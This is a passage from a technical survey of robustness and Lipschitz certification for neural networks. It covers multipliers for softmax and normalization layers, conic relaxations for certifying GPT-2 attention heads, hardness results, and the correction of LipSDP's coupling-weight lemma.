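For constraints about zero, the D and G weights also give the complete set of multipliers, up to adding positive semidefinite matrices. The output is y = κx with κ between 0 and β, so the condition is Q + κ(S + Sᵀ) + κ²R ⪰ 0 on that interval. A quadratic matrix polynomial that is positive semidefinite on [0, β] equals a sum of squares plus κ(β − κ) times a positive semidefinite matrix. That matrix gives the weight D from the second view, and the skew-symmetric weight G accounts for the part of M that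 cancels in the polynomial.

### Large layers, one block at a time

Full-block multipliers are practical only for small nonlinearities, as Vahedi Noori and colleagues acknowledge for ReLU. A single full-block multiplier for a whole transformer is infeasible.

The multiplier can, however, be block-diagonal, with one full block for each softmax. For twelve attention heads with ten logits each, a joint polytope would have 46¹² corners, about 9 × 10¹⁹. Treating the heads one at a time requires 12 · 46 = 552 corner conditions. Ataei's certificates for GPT-2 also handle one head at a time.

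Splitting gives up all cross terms between blocks, which can loosen the bound. If each ReLU in the three-ReLU network is its own block, only the diagonal weights remain, and the Lipschitz bound rises from 1.1817 back to 1.2528. Nobody has measured how much splitting by attention head loosens the bound. Splitting by head also does not shorten the rows, so a query that attends to 1,024 tokens still has 523,777 corners of its own.

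Rows get shorter when only a few logits change. If the query is fixed and only k tokens vary, the other logits are constants. One logit, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, can replace them all without changing any output, because the constant tokens always split their share of the attention in the same proportions. With three varying tokens out of 1,024, four logits and seven corners remain. This works for a single head or for the first layer of a network, but in later layers of a causal transformer, a change to one token can affect every later token.

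## Fourth view: split the layer into scalar operations or lift it into a conic program

Full-block multipliers become too large for long contexts, and most transformer verifiers don't use a multiplier for the whole layer. They bound its individual operations instead. Softmax consists of exponentials, a sum and a division, and normalization consists of squares, a mean, a root and a division. Exponentials, squares and roots are simple scalar functions that can be bounded without a new theorem about softmax, and a program that can bound each operation can handle any layer built from them.

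Splitting a layer into scalar operations loses the relations between them. Lifting keeps many of these relations by treating products of the layer's variables as additional unknowns in a larger convex program.

### What splitting loses

MaxMin, which sorts a pair of numbers, shows the loss in its simplest form. Pauli and colleagues rewrite it as two ReLUs with a skip connection:

```
max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
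min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
```

The formulas are exact, and LipSDP's constraint is valid for each ReLU. But the smallest ρ that satisfies the resulting LMI is 2, which gives a Lipschitz bound of √2 for a function whose true constant is 1.

The factor arises because the LMI treats the difference quotients of the two ReLUs, q₁ and q₂, as unrelated. Both lie between 0 and 1, and with d = Δx₁ − Δx₂, the outputs change by Δx₂ + q₁d and Δx₂ + q₂d. The LMI allows q₁ = q₂ = 1, in which case both outputs change by Δx₁. The input change (1, 0) would then produce the output change (1, 1), which is √2 times as long.

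In fact ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z, so q₁ + q₂ = 1 whenever d is not zero. With this equation,

```
‖Δy‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 2q₁(1 − q₁)d² ≤ ‖Δx‖²,
```

and the bound of 1 is back. The missing equation is equivalent to sum preservation, which the GroupSort constraints use directly.

Splitting softmax also requires an interval for every input, because exponentials and reciprocals have no finite slope limit on their whole domains. Suppose two logits differ by z = x₂ − x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The first output is 1/(1 + eᶻ). On this interval, the slope of the exponential reaches 7.39. The denominator can be as small as 1.14, where the slope of the reciprocal is −0.776. Separate slope constraints for the two functions therefore allow the output to change 5.73 times as fast as z, while the true limit is ¼. The constraints are this loose because they omit the fact that the reciprocal is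 almost flat where the exponential is steep, since the denominator is large there.

For normalization, bounding the squares separately can be enough to make the result loose. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) divides layer normalization into centring, variance, reciprocal square root and product to bound rounding errors. Ataei calculates how much a coordinate-wise split loosens the bound when the input itself varies. A perturbation y of length at most ρ contributes a term ‖Py‖²/d to the variance, and this term is at most ρ²/d. Linear bounds on the separate squares have to allow every coordinate to be large at once, and together they give (d − 1)ρ²/d. For the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small, this is 767 times as large as ρ²/d.

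Ataei generalizes this example to any function whose value and slope are zero at the nominal input, such as the part of a transformer block left after subtracting its linearization. If an affine upper bound holds at two opposite corners of a box, then the bound's value at the centre is at least the average of the function's values at those corners, although the function itself is zero at the centre. Every operation adds such an excess, so the verifier computes a sum of separate maxima instead of the maximum of the sum, and for a single layer no choice of slopes can avoid this.

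In 132 tests on blocks of GPT-2, this theory predicted a median overestimate by a factor of 140. Bounds from CROWN, a widely used verifier that passes linear upper and lower bounds through every operation, were consistent with the theory. At the two smaller perturbation sizes, they were 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum of maxima. The argument applies only to affine bounds. A quadratic constraint avoids the factor of 767 because it can bound the whole sum ‖Py‖² at once.

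### Linear and convex bounds on softmax

Verifiers usually start from an interval for each logit and look for functions of the logits that lie above and below each softmax output. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, start from the form

```
p₁ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ − x₁)),     summed over j ≠ 1.
```

On an interval, the exponential and the reciprocal each lie below the chord between their endpoints and above each of their tangents. Earlier verifiers replaced both functions with chords and tangents and composed the results to get linear bounds on p₁.

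Wei and colleagues postpone the linearization. One of their upper bounds keeps the sum of exponentials and replaces only the reciprocal with a chord. Another starts from the logarithm, log p₁ = x₁ − log(exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)). This is concave in the logits, so only the final exponential needs a chord. They prove that the logarithmic upper bound is never looser than the sum-of-exponentials bound, which is never looser than the linear bound.

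The three formulas give very different upper bounds even for two logits. If the difference between the logits lies between −2 and 2, the bounds at equal logits are 0.665, 0.790 and 0.912, while the true output is 0.5. The linear bound of 0.912 is worse there than the constant bound 0.881, the output's maximum on that interval.

CROWN accepts only linear bounds, so Wei and colleagues linearize once, by taking a tangent plane to the finished curved bound, instead of at every step. On a medium-sized attention network for MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 5/256, this raised the share of certified test images from 30.0% to 71.6%. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the gain was at most 2.2 percentage points.

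For fixed intervals, an exact answer is possible. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, do not bound the softmax outputs one by one. They directly minimize cᵀsoftmax(s), where c holds the coefficients with which the rest of the network uses the outputs. With yⱼ = exp(sⱼ), this is the ratio

```
(c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ) / (y₁ + … + yₙ).
```

The ratio is monotone in each yⱼ when the others are fixed, so its minimum over the box is at a corner. At that corner, the scores with the smallest coefficients are at their upper limits and the rest are at their lower limits. After sorting c, we therefore need to check only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ corners.

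In a CROWN-style verifier, this raised the certified share from 20.3% to 77.8% for classifying MNIST zeros and ones, with 16 tokens and pixel changes of up to 0.03. On all ten digits, with changes of up to 0.02, the share was only 12.9%, compared with 3.3% for CROWN. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no valid bound computed from c and the score intervals alone can be tighter. The remaining looseness must come from other sources, such as treating the scores as independent of each other and of the token values.

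Some claims need no bound on softmax. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies which token receives the most attention. Softmax preserves the order of its inputs, so it is enough to show that one score stays above all the others.

### The moment matrix

Ataei uses lifting to certify one attention head. Each token varies in a ball, an ellipsoid or a box around its nominal value, and the goal is an upper bound on the head's output in a fixed direction c. Let uⱼ be the perturbation of token j and aⱼ the attention weight that it receives, and stack all of them into one long vector ξ. The scores contain products of query and key perturbations. The output contains products of each weight aⱼ with the perturbation uⱼ. The moment matrix

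```
X = [ 1   ξᵀ ]
    [ ξ   Y  ]
```

has a separate unknown in Y for every product of two entries of ξ. The scores and the output are then linear functions of X. For a real input, Y = ξξᵀ, so X is positive semidefinite and has rank one. The rank condition is not convex. The relaxation drops it and requires only X ⪰ 0.

This is closer to a search for multipliers than it may seem. Write z for the vector [1; ξ], and suppose that the task is to bound zᵀFz under constraints zᵀM₁z ≥ 0, zᵀM₂z ≥ 0 and so on. The relaxation maximizes tr(FX) subject to tr(MₖX) ≥ 0 for every k. Its dual problem looks for the smallest γ for which there are weights wₖ ≥ 0 with

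```
F + w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + …  ⪯  γE,
```

where E has a 1 in its upper left corner and zeros elsewhere. This is an LMI whose multiplier is a weighted sum of the listed constraints. So lifting with quadratic constraints does involve multipliers, and the solver finds the best combination. The advantage for attention is that tokens, scores and weights share one matrix, so a constraint can link where a head attends to what it reads there.

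### An exponential cone below and a secant above

The exponential in softmax is not quadratic, so it needs a different kind of constraint. Let τ be the log-sum-exp of the scores and let tⱼ = sⱼ − τ, so that aⱼ = exp(tⱼ). The inequality aⱼ ≥ exp(tⱼ) is convex, and Ataei imposes it exactly with an exponential cone, which modern solvers handle directly. The cone constraint is equivalent to adding a linear constraint for every tangent of the exponential.

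The opposite inequality is not convex. The relaxation replaces it with aⱼ ≤ ℓⱼ(tⱼ), where ℓⱼ is the secant through the two endpoints of a certified interval for tⱼ. If the interval runs from t_lo to t_hi and has width w, the largest distance between the secant and the exponential is

```
D = exp(t_lo)·(1 − k + k·log k),     k = (eʷ − 1)/w,
```

and D is at most (w²/8)·exp(t_hi). For a weight between 0.1 and 0.2, the secant is at most 0.0086 too high. If the upper limit falls to 0.141, which halves w, the error drops to 0.0018.

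Multiplying known constraints together tightens the relaxation further. Multiplying the equation Σaⱼ = 1 by any other variable gives a linear equation in X, just as the sum identity gave free multipliers for softmax. Another product, (aⱼ − aⱼ_lo)(aⱼ_hi − aⱼ) ≥ 0, is a quadratic constraint with constant terms. In Ataei's experiments on small artificial heads, weakening only this constraint spoiled the accuracy for small perturbations.

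### Second-order accuracy

Let r be the bound from the relaxation and p* the true worst case. Ataei's main theorem is

```
0 ≤ r − p* ≤ K + ηR + ½ Σⱼ (aⱼ_hi − aⱼ_lo)·νⱼ.
```

The term K comes from the secants. The relaxation can give token j up to Dⱼ too much attention, but this raises the bound only if the token's value in the direction c exceeds the head's average output. K therefore weights each Dⱼ by how far that value can lie above a lower limit on the output. In the second term, η limits the contribution of the product of query and key perturbations to a score, and R is half the range of the values. The last term covers the interaction between a token's weight and its value, where νⱼ is the most the value can change.

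For a perturbation of size ρ, all three terms shrink like ρ², while the head's output changes roughly in proportion to ρ, so the relative error goes to zero as ρ does. Ataei also gives a two-token example in which the error is proportional to ρ², so no analysis could prove a better order for this relaxation.

Bounds that use only the score intervals and the value ranges cannot reach this accuracy. Suppose a token moves along a line on which its score rises while its value falls. A method that uses only the two intervals must allow the highest score together with the highest value, which never occur together. In Ataei's example of this kind, the error is proportional to ρ and remains a fixed share of the output's movement, however small the perturbation. The softmax optimum of Rezazadeh and Davoodi has the same limitation, even though it is exact for softmax itself.

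### Results on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested the certificate on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five text prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. The query was at position 4, 8 or 12, counting from zero, so the head attended to 5, 9 or 13 tokens. Each normalized token could vary within a ball whose radius was a fixed fraction of the token's norm, and c was the direction of the head's nominal output.

Solvers return approximate answers, so the optimum they report may not be a valid bound. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run on artificial heads, the reported optimum was below a value that the relaxation could attain. For GPT-2, Ataei therefore uses the weights of the dual problem, which give a valid bound even if they are not optimal, and adds a correction for their remaining errors.

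The table shows median gaps for queries at position 4, as a share of the output's full range. α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that optimizes the slopes of its linear bounds. Both used the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues.

| Query | Radius, share of token norm | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.2% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0039 |
| fixed | 2% | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.048 |
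| varying | 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.0093 |
| varying | 1% | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

Ataei measured the gaps against the exact worst case when the query was fixed, and against the worst input found by a search when it varied. The conic certificate was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of four to twenty. CROWN's gap also shrank at least as fast as ρ² in these tests, so its disadvantage is a larger constant rather than a slower rate.

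The accuracy holds only at small radii. GPT-2's attention scores are sensitive to changes in the normalized tokens, and the assumptions behind the second-order regime hold only up to about 0.4% of a token's norm. At a radius of 2%, the median gap across all three query positions was 21% of the output's range. For one prompt at a radius of 1%, dividing the score intervals and certifying each part separately reduced the median gap from 8.7% to 2.0%, using 24 semidefinite programs per head.

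The certificate is also slow. A head of GPT-2 small reads each token only through its query, key and value, which have 64 coordinates each. Every token therefore needs only 192 coordinates instead of 768, plus one for its attention weight. Even so, the semidefinite programs are large:

| Query position | Tokens attended to | Length of ξ | Median solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 965 | 22 seconds |
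| 8 | 9 | 1,737 | 115 seconds |
| 12 | 13 | 2,509 | 382 seconds |

The moment matrix has one more row than ξ has entries. CROWN takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for a head at position 4, and α-CROWN takes 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. Ataei notes that the theorem still holds if only certain submatrices of X must be positive semidefinite, one per token, each with at most 386 rows. The program would then grow in proportion to the number of tokens, but nobody has measured how much accuracy this loses in practice.

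### The product of query and key is the hard part

Certifying an attention head is NP-hard even with two tokens and fixed values. In Ataei's proof, the two tokens vary in boxes, and the score between them is uᵀQu′. The score reaches its maximum at corners of the boxes, where every entry of u and u′ is +1 or −1. For a suitable matrix Q built from a graph, this maximum determines the largest number of edges that can be cut by dividing the vertices into two groups, which is NP-hard to compute. Softmax preserves the hardness because the output increases with the score.

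Approximation is also hard once the score can vary over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2, since no polynomial-time method can then always come within 1/200 of the output's range unless P = NP. The complexity for balls instead of boxes is still open when there are more than two tokens or the values vary.

If the query is fixed, the difficulty disappears although softmax is still there. Let hⱼ be the value of token j in the direction c. The output is at least λ exactly when

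```
Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) ≥ 0.
```

Each term now depends on only one token, so one can maximize the terms separately and search for the λ at which the maxima sum to zero. Ataei solved 17,280 GPT-2 cases this way, with a median time of 0.13 seconds. The worst case is also easy to compute for any query if each token comes from an explicit list of alternatives, such as synonyms.

Recent work on verifiers has therefore focused on bounding the product of query and key entries. If a query entry q and a key entry k have lower limits q_lo and k_lo, then (q − q_lo)(k − k_lo) ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives a linear lower bound on qk. The upper limits give a second lower bound. Verifiers usually pick one of the two in advance. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead optimizes a mixture of the two for each claim being verified.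 For a three-layer model on Yelp reviews, this raised the average certified radius from 0.1300 to 0.1415, but took up to 100 seconds per case instead of 21.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use the larger of the two planes A and B. They write it as A + ReLU(B − A) so that existing ReLU methods apply, and they report better precision on most of their 1,400 tasks. A moment matrix can include both planes at once, because each is linear in the matrix's entries.

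The hardness result limits how much better softmax multipliers can help. When query and key both vary in boxes, even the complete set of multipliers for softmax would leave an NP-hard problem, and the bound on the query-key product may determine how tight the certificate is. But the result concerns the worst case over all possible heads, so it does not rule out practical gains from better softmax bounds. The jump from 20.3% to 77.8% on MNIST came from the softmax step alone.

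Some systems have no such product. The logits may come from a fixed query, the last linear layer of a classifier, or a linear system in a feedback loop. Softmax may then be the only nonlinearity between two linear maps, and a better multiplier for it improves the certificate directly.

### Normalization, depth and feedback

Ataei's certificate covers one head and takes the normalized tokens as inputs, so it does not cover layer normalization. Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested models with one block and no layer normalization, and Chen and Cannon (2026) removed layer normalization from their model in *Successive Convex Optimization for Transformer Encoder Model Predictive Control*.

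RMSNorm would in fact fit into a moment matrix without a new kind of cone, although no published certificate appears to use this. After the gain has moved into the next layer, quadratic equations describe the layer exactly:

```
y = κx,     ‖y‖²/d + εκ² = 1,     κ ≥ 0.
```

For a fixed input x, dropping the rank condition allows κ to be too small but not too large, just as the exponential cone is exact on one side. If κ lies between κ₁ and κ₂, the constraints (y − κ₁x)ᵀ(κ₂x − y) ≥ 0 and (κ − κ₁)(κ₂ − κ) ≥ 0 limit the error on the other side to

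```
(κ₂ − κ₁)² / (4(κ₁ + κ₂)),
```

which again shrinks with the square of the interval's width. For width 768, the moment matrix of x, y and κ has 1,538 rows. Layer normalization works in the same way after centring.

Depth is a separate obstacle. The residual connection adds the outputs of all heads, so we can add their certified bounds, but the sum may combine worst cases that never occur together for any single input. The multilayer perceptron and the following blocks also need their own bounds. All of these certificates assume bounded perturbations, because the secant is defined only over a bounded interval.

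None of the certificates covers feedback over unlimited time. Chen and Cannon come closest, with a transformer that predicts the water level in a two-tank system. They bound softmax through log-sum-exp, write each product as a difference of two squares, and improve a control plan by solving a series of convex problems. Each plan covers 20 steps, whereas a stability proof has to cover infinitely many. An IQC does this with an LMI of fixed size, while a moment matrix for K steps grows with K. A one-step certificate could still prove that a loop never leaves a given set, by showing that every state in the set leads to a state in the set, but it would not prove that the loop settles.

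## Whether a multiplier valid around one point is valid between any two inputs

A certificate for a feedback loop can support three claims, and each needs its own kind of constraint. Stability about zero means that a disturbance of finite energy causes a response of finite energy, after which the loop settles at zero. A constraint about zero is enough to show this. A constant input can instead hold the loop at another equilibrium, where the layer F has a resting input x*. Stability about that equilibrium needs a constraint on the shifted function F(x* + x) − F(x*). An incremental gain bound limits the difference between the responses to any two disturbances to a fixed multiple of the difference between the disturbances. It needs an incremental constraint, and for a network without feedback it is a Lipschitz bound. According to *Nonlinear Bode Diagrams for MIMO Systems via IQCs* (2026), the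 analysis of a loop yields an incremental gain bound if the nonlinearities satisfy incremental IQCs.

An incremental constraint supports all three claims. The reverse is false, as a loop studied by Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025), in *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*, shows. The linear part is

```
G(z) = g(2z + 0.92) / (z(z − 0.5)),
```

in negative feedback with a scalar function that has slopes in [0, 1]. The table gives the gain bounds that Zames–Falb multipliers prove for it.

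| g | About zero, odd function | About any constant equilibrium | Between any two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.39 | 3.76 | 12.76 |
| 0.7 | 4.69 | 5.73 | not proved |
| 0.8 | 7.07 | 10.96 | not proved |
| 0.9 | 12.42 | 121.28 | not proved |
| 1.0 | 31.74 | no filter works | not proved |

The first column of bounds uses filters with a negative weight, which are valid only for odd functions, and the second uses only nonnegative weights. The value 12.76 comes from the circle criterion, which uses the single weight without a filter. That constraint also holds for differences between two inputs and their outputs, so 12.76 also bounds the incremental gain.

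Simulations show that some of the gaps are real. In Heath and Carrasco (2024), *Multiplier analysis of Lurye systems with power signals*, the loop with g = 1 and a saturation oscillates forever under a constant input of 2.7. The loop with g = 0.9 and a deadzone, which outputs zero for inputs smaller than 0.2, is provably stable about every constant equilibrium. But when Heath and colleagues applied an input that repeats every five steps, the response never settled into a cycle, and its Lyapunov exponent was positive (0.012), which indicates chaos.

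With one copy of G per logit, the bounds in the last two columns apply unchanged to softmax with inverse temperature 2, whose slopes lie in [0, 1]. The bounds in the first column do not apply with three or more logits, because softmax is then not odd.

### The coupling weights in LipSDP

The best-known mistake of this kind is in the original LipSDP paper. Fazlyab and colleagues allowed not only diagonal matrices T but all matrices of the form

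```
T = Σᵢ λᵢᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ + Σ_{i<j} λᵢⱼ (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ,     all λ ≥ 0.
```

Their Lemma 1 asserts that 2ΔyᵀT(Δx − Δy) ≥ 0 for each such T if the same function with slopes in [0, 1] acts on every coordinate. For a pair of neurons, this means

```
(Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)((Δxᵢ − Δxⱼ) − (Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)) ≥ 0.
```

The number of weights grows from n to n(n + 1)/2. In the experiments, the resulting bounds almost matched a simple lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, which looked like evidence that the bounds were accurate.

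Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found a network with two tanh neurons for which the program fails. Its weights are W₀ = (−1, −1)ᵀ and W₁ = (−1, 1), and its hidden biases are −1 and 1. With the output bias of −0.5, the network computes

```
f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.
```

Between −π/2 and π/2, this stays within 0.0843 of cos x. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. Now choose T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ. Both entries of W₀ are equal, so TW₀ = 0, and W₁ᵀW₁ happens to equal T. The LipSDP inequality becomes

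```
[ −ρ     0  ]
[  0    −T  ]  ⪯  0,
```

which holds for every ρ ≥ 0. The program therefore certifies an arbitrarily small Lipschitz bound, although the output falls from 1.02 at x = 0 to nearly −0.5 for large x.

Both neurons receive the same change in input, −Δx. The pair inequality then reduces to −(Δh₁ − Δh₂)² ≥ 0, so their outputs would have to change by the same amount, and the output weights −1 and 1 would cancel the two changes. But their different biases put the neurons on different parts of the tanh curve, which can be nearly flat for one and steep for the other.

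Pauli and colleagues also refute the lemma directly with two ReLUs. Let their inputs go from (−1.5, 0) to (0, 1). The inputs change by (1.5, 1) and the outputs by (0, 1), so with the same T the constraint evaluates to

```
2 · (0 − 1) · ((1.5 − 1) − (0 − 1)) = −3.
```

(The paper prints −2, but only the sign matters.)

The pair inequality without the Δs holds for a single input, because xᵢ and xⱼ are two arguments of the same function and the slope restriction applies to them. The lemma wrongly applies the same inequality to changes between two inputs, where each neuron has its own change function. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, explain that the increment σ(vᵢ + Δvᵢ) − σ(vᵢ) depends on the starting value vᵢ, which generally differs between neurons. In the ReLU example, the first neuron turns a change δ into ReLU(δ − 1.5) and the second turns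 it into ReLU(δ).

For ReLU, the lemma holds only if every coupling weight Tᵢⱼ is zero. Suppose neuron i is active at both inputs, neuron j is inactive at both, and no other neuron's input changes. Then the only nonzero entry of Δy is Δxᵢ, the only nonzero entry of Δx − Δy is Δxⱼ, and the left-hand side of the constraint is 2TᵢⱼΔxᵢΔxⱼ. Since Δxᵢ and Δxⱼ can each have either sign, the constraint holds for all such pairs of inputs only if Tᵢⱼ is zero.

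The correction therefore rules out all the coupling weights, and with them the most accurate version of LipSDP. Pauli and colleagues restate the theorem for diagonal T, so the versions with one weight per neuron or per layer remain valid. The coupled version can return values below the true constant, so closeness to the lower bound in the original experiments is not evidence for it. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) still allowed a band of off-diagonal entries in T. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, repeat the correction and use the diagonal inequality for training. Their parameterization produces exactly the networks that satisfy this inequality.

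The coupling weights came from work on the stability of systems with repeated nonlinearities, where they are valid. They are also valid for the values of a single input, which is how *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) uses them.

### Moving to another equilibrium

Zames–Falb filters with nonnegative weights are valid about every constant equilibrium. Heath and Carrasco prove this for a scalar function by shifting the function to its resting input. The shifted function is still monotone with the same slope range, so the same filter and gain bound apply. Shifting also keeps the potentials of softmax and the normalization layers convex, so the argument covers them too.

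Negative weights do not carry over in general, because an odd function is usually no longer odd after a shift. For RMSNorm with ε = 0, every negative weight is invalid about an equilibrium x* ≠ 0. If the first input deviates from x* by a large positive multiple of x*, the output does not change, so this step adds nothing to the unfiltered sum. If the next input has a different direction, its output change has a negative inner product with x*. A negative weight on the previous input then adds a positive term to the right-hand side of the Zames–Falb inequality. This term grows without limit as the first deviation grows, so the inequality fails once that deviation is large enough.

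Only some of the ordering weights for softmax remain valid. If two logits are equal at x*, their outputs are also equal there, and after a disturbance the larger logit has the larger output. The doubly stochastic matrix D may therefore mix logits that are equal at x*, but in general no others.

RMSNorm keeps more of its D and G weights. At the input x* + Δx, the output is κ(x* + Δx), and at rest it is κ*x*. Any matrix D with Dx* = 0 removes the two terms with x*, so

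```
DΔy = κDΔx.
```

If D is positive semidefinite, then ΔxᵀDΔy ≥ 0. If G is skew-symmetric with Gx* = 0, then ΔxᵀGΔy = 0. The weights can therefore be nonzero in all directions perpendicular to x*, which leaves (d − 1)² of the d² weights. For layer normalization, they must also map the vector of ones to zero. A Lipschitz bound must allow for every x*, so all of these weights would have to be zero, because only the zero matrix maps every x* to zero.

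Linear identities, such as the fixed sum of softmax outputs or the sum preservation that Pauli and colleagues used for GroupSort, hold unchanged around every equilibrium.

### Filters on differences between signals

Kulkarni and Safonov proved in 2002, in *Incremental positivity nonpreservation by stability multipliers*, that dynamic multipliers do not in general preserve incremental positivity. The warning in Heath and Wills that the input-output map may be discontinuous rests on this result. A ReLU over two instants is enough to show the failure. Let one input signal be (−3, 0) and the other (−1, 1). The inputs differ by (2, 1) and the outputs by (0, 1). With the filter weight 0.9 on the previous input, the Zames–Falb inequality for the differences would require

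```
1 · 1  ≥  0.9 · 1 · 2,
```

which is false.

When we compare two inputs, the function that maps their difference Δx to the difference in outputs at time t is F(x′(t) + Δx) − F(x′(t)), where x′ is the reference signal. If x′ varies over time, so does this function's potential, and the potentials in the Zames–Falb proof no longer cancel.

The potentials also cancel if x′ repeats with period T and the shift is a multiple of T. Altshuller used filters with weights only at those delays to show that a loop with a periodic input has a unique periodic response that attracts all others. Heath and colleagues prove that no other Zames–Falb filter works for every nonlinearity of period T. In their example with g = 0.7, suitable filters exist for periods of three and five steps, but not for even periods or odd periods of seven or more. For g ≥ 0.8, none exist for any period longer than one step. In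 continuous time, a loop that has a suitable filter for every period already satisfies the circle criterion, so requiring a filter for every period certifies no additional loops.

A guarantee around one point can be much weaker than a guarantee between any two inputs. In an example by Fromion and Safonov that Heath and colleagues revisit, a filter proves finite gain at a loop gain of 909, while the circle criterion works only up to 20.77. At 909, the input sin(2t) produces one of two steady oscillations, depending on the initial state. With a deadzone, some responses repeat only every three periods of the input.

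Some systems have incremental bounds that don't require these multipliers. *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems* (Miller, 2025) uses a linear program to bound the incremental gain when the matrices of the linear part have only nonnegative entries and the nonlinearity satisfies |Δy| ≤ B|Δx| entry by entry for a known matrix B. Softmax satisfies this condition with every entry of B equal to ¼. With n logits, however, this B allows an output to change by n/4 when every logit changes by at most one, while the true limit is ½. *A note on incremental stability of externally positive Lurie systems* (Drummond, Guiver and Turner, 2025) proves incremental stability for a related class that includes multivariable systems. Neither result applies directly to transformers, because their weights have both signs.

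### Why one scalar weight survives

*Simultaneous state and exogenous input estimation for nonlinear systems* (2015) lists functions that satisfy ΔxᵀSΔy ≥ 0, a constraint with only a cross term, as "incrementally positively real". *Regularized Model Predictive Control via Contractivity and Implicit Lur'e Analysis* (2026) uses the case S = I for monotone functions. The following derivation, which is not a published theorem, shows how much freedom such a constraint leaves for a Lipschitz bound in the case of softmax and normalization.

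Take a softmax with n ≥ 3 logits. For two inputs very close together, Δs = JΔx, where J = Diag(s) − ssᵀ. Let logits i and j be equal and far above all the others, so that s approaches the midpoint of an edge of the simplex. Then J approaches ¼ddᵀ with d = eᵢ − eⱼ, and the constraint becomes

```
¼ (Δxᵀ S d)(dᵀ Δx) ≥ 0     for every Δx.
```

A product of two linear functions is nonnegative everywhere only if one is a nonnegative multiple of the other. Hence S(eᵢ − eⱼ) = cᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ) with cᵢⱼ ≥ 0. Now add the equations for (i, j) and (j, k). The left-hand sides add up to S(eᵢ − e_k), so

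```
cᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ) + cⱼₖ(eⱼ − eₖ) = cᵢₖ(eᵢ − eₖ).
```

Comparing the entries at i and k shows that all three numbers are equal. S therefore multiplies every mean-zero vector by the same c, so S = cI + q1ᵀ for some vector q. The second term contributes nothing because 1ᵀΔs = 0. Conversely, every c ≥ 0 is valid because softmax is monotone.

For RMSNorm, take two nearby inputs in the direction of a unit vector u, so long that ε is negligible. Up to a positive factor, Δy is the part of Δx perpendicular to u. With Δx proportional to u + tw, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to u, the constraint becomes

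```
t·uᵀSw + t²·wᵀSw ≥ 0     for every t.
```

For small t the first term dominates, and it changes sign with t, so uᵀSw = 0. This holds for every w perpendicular to u, so Sᵀu is a multiple of u. If every vector is an eigenvector of Sᵀ, then S = cI. The same argument works for layer normalization with at least three coordinates, up to terms that vanish because its outputs sum to zero.

Weights that couple tokens or instants also disappear. Let Sᵢⱼ multiply the input change Δxᵢ of copy i and the output change Δyⱼ of copy j. Suppose copy i has an input at which its output barely changes, such as a softmax input with one logit far above the rest or an RMSNorm input with a very large norm. Δxᵢ is still arbitrary, so ΔxᵢᵀSᵢⱼΔyⱼ can take any value unless SᵢⱼΔyⱼ = 0. Both the token-coupling matrices and the Zames–Falb filters therefore reduce to one scalar weight for each layer, token and instant.

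An example from Revay and colleagues shows that requiring equal weights can make a proof fail. Two elementwise neurons feed back into themselves through a matrix with first row (0, a) and second row (0, b). With separate weights, one can prove that the network has a unique solution for every a if b < 1. The proof with equal weights also requires a² < 4(1 − b).

Bounding the inputs slightly enlarges the set of valid multipliers for softmax. If every attention weight is at least s_min, then S = I + E is valid for every matrix E with zero row and column sums and spectral norm at most 2s_min. This follows because ΔxᵀJΔx is at least s_min‖Δx‖² for mean-zero Δx, while the norm of J is at most ½. For RMSNorm with ε = 0, S must equal cI even if the inputs are restricted to a small region, because an open set of eigenvectors is enough to determine S. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a root mean square of 1, uᵀSw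 can be at most about 0.006c.

### What quadratic terms add

The derivation also covers constraints with a further term ΔyᵀRΔy when R is negative semidefinite, since such a term only makes the inequality harder to satisfy. S is still a scalar, but R can differ between directions, and for softmax this is useful. Let a be the total output of any group of logits. Then

```
ΔxᵀΔs ≥ 4(Δa)².
```

The proof uses the average Jacobian J̄, which satisfies Δs = J̄Δx. Let v be the vector with ones on the group and zeros elsewhere. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (vᵀJ̄Δx)² ≤ (vᵀJ̄v)(ΔxᵀJ̄Δx). The factor vᵀJ̄v is an average of values a(1 − a), so it is at most ¼.

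Consider again the network that adds one number to eight of 16 logits, subtracts it from the other eight, and returns a signed sum of the outputs. The single weight certifies a bound of 4. Let z be the change in the input, p the change in the total output of the eight logits that receive +z, and q the change in the total of the outputs with a plus sign. Since ΔxᵀΔs = 2zp, two group constraints give

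```
2zp ≥ 4p²     and     2zp ≥ 4q².
```

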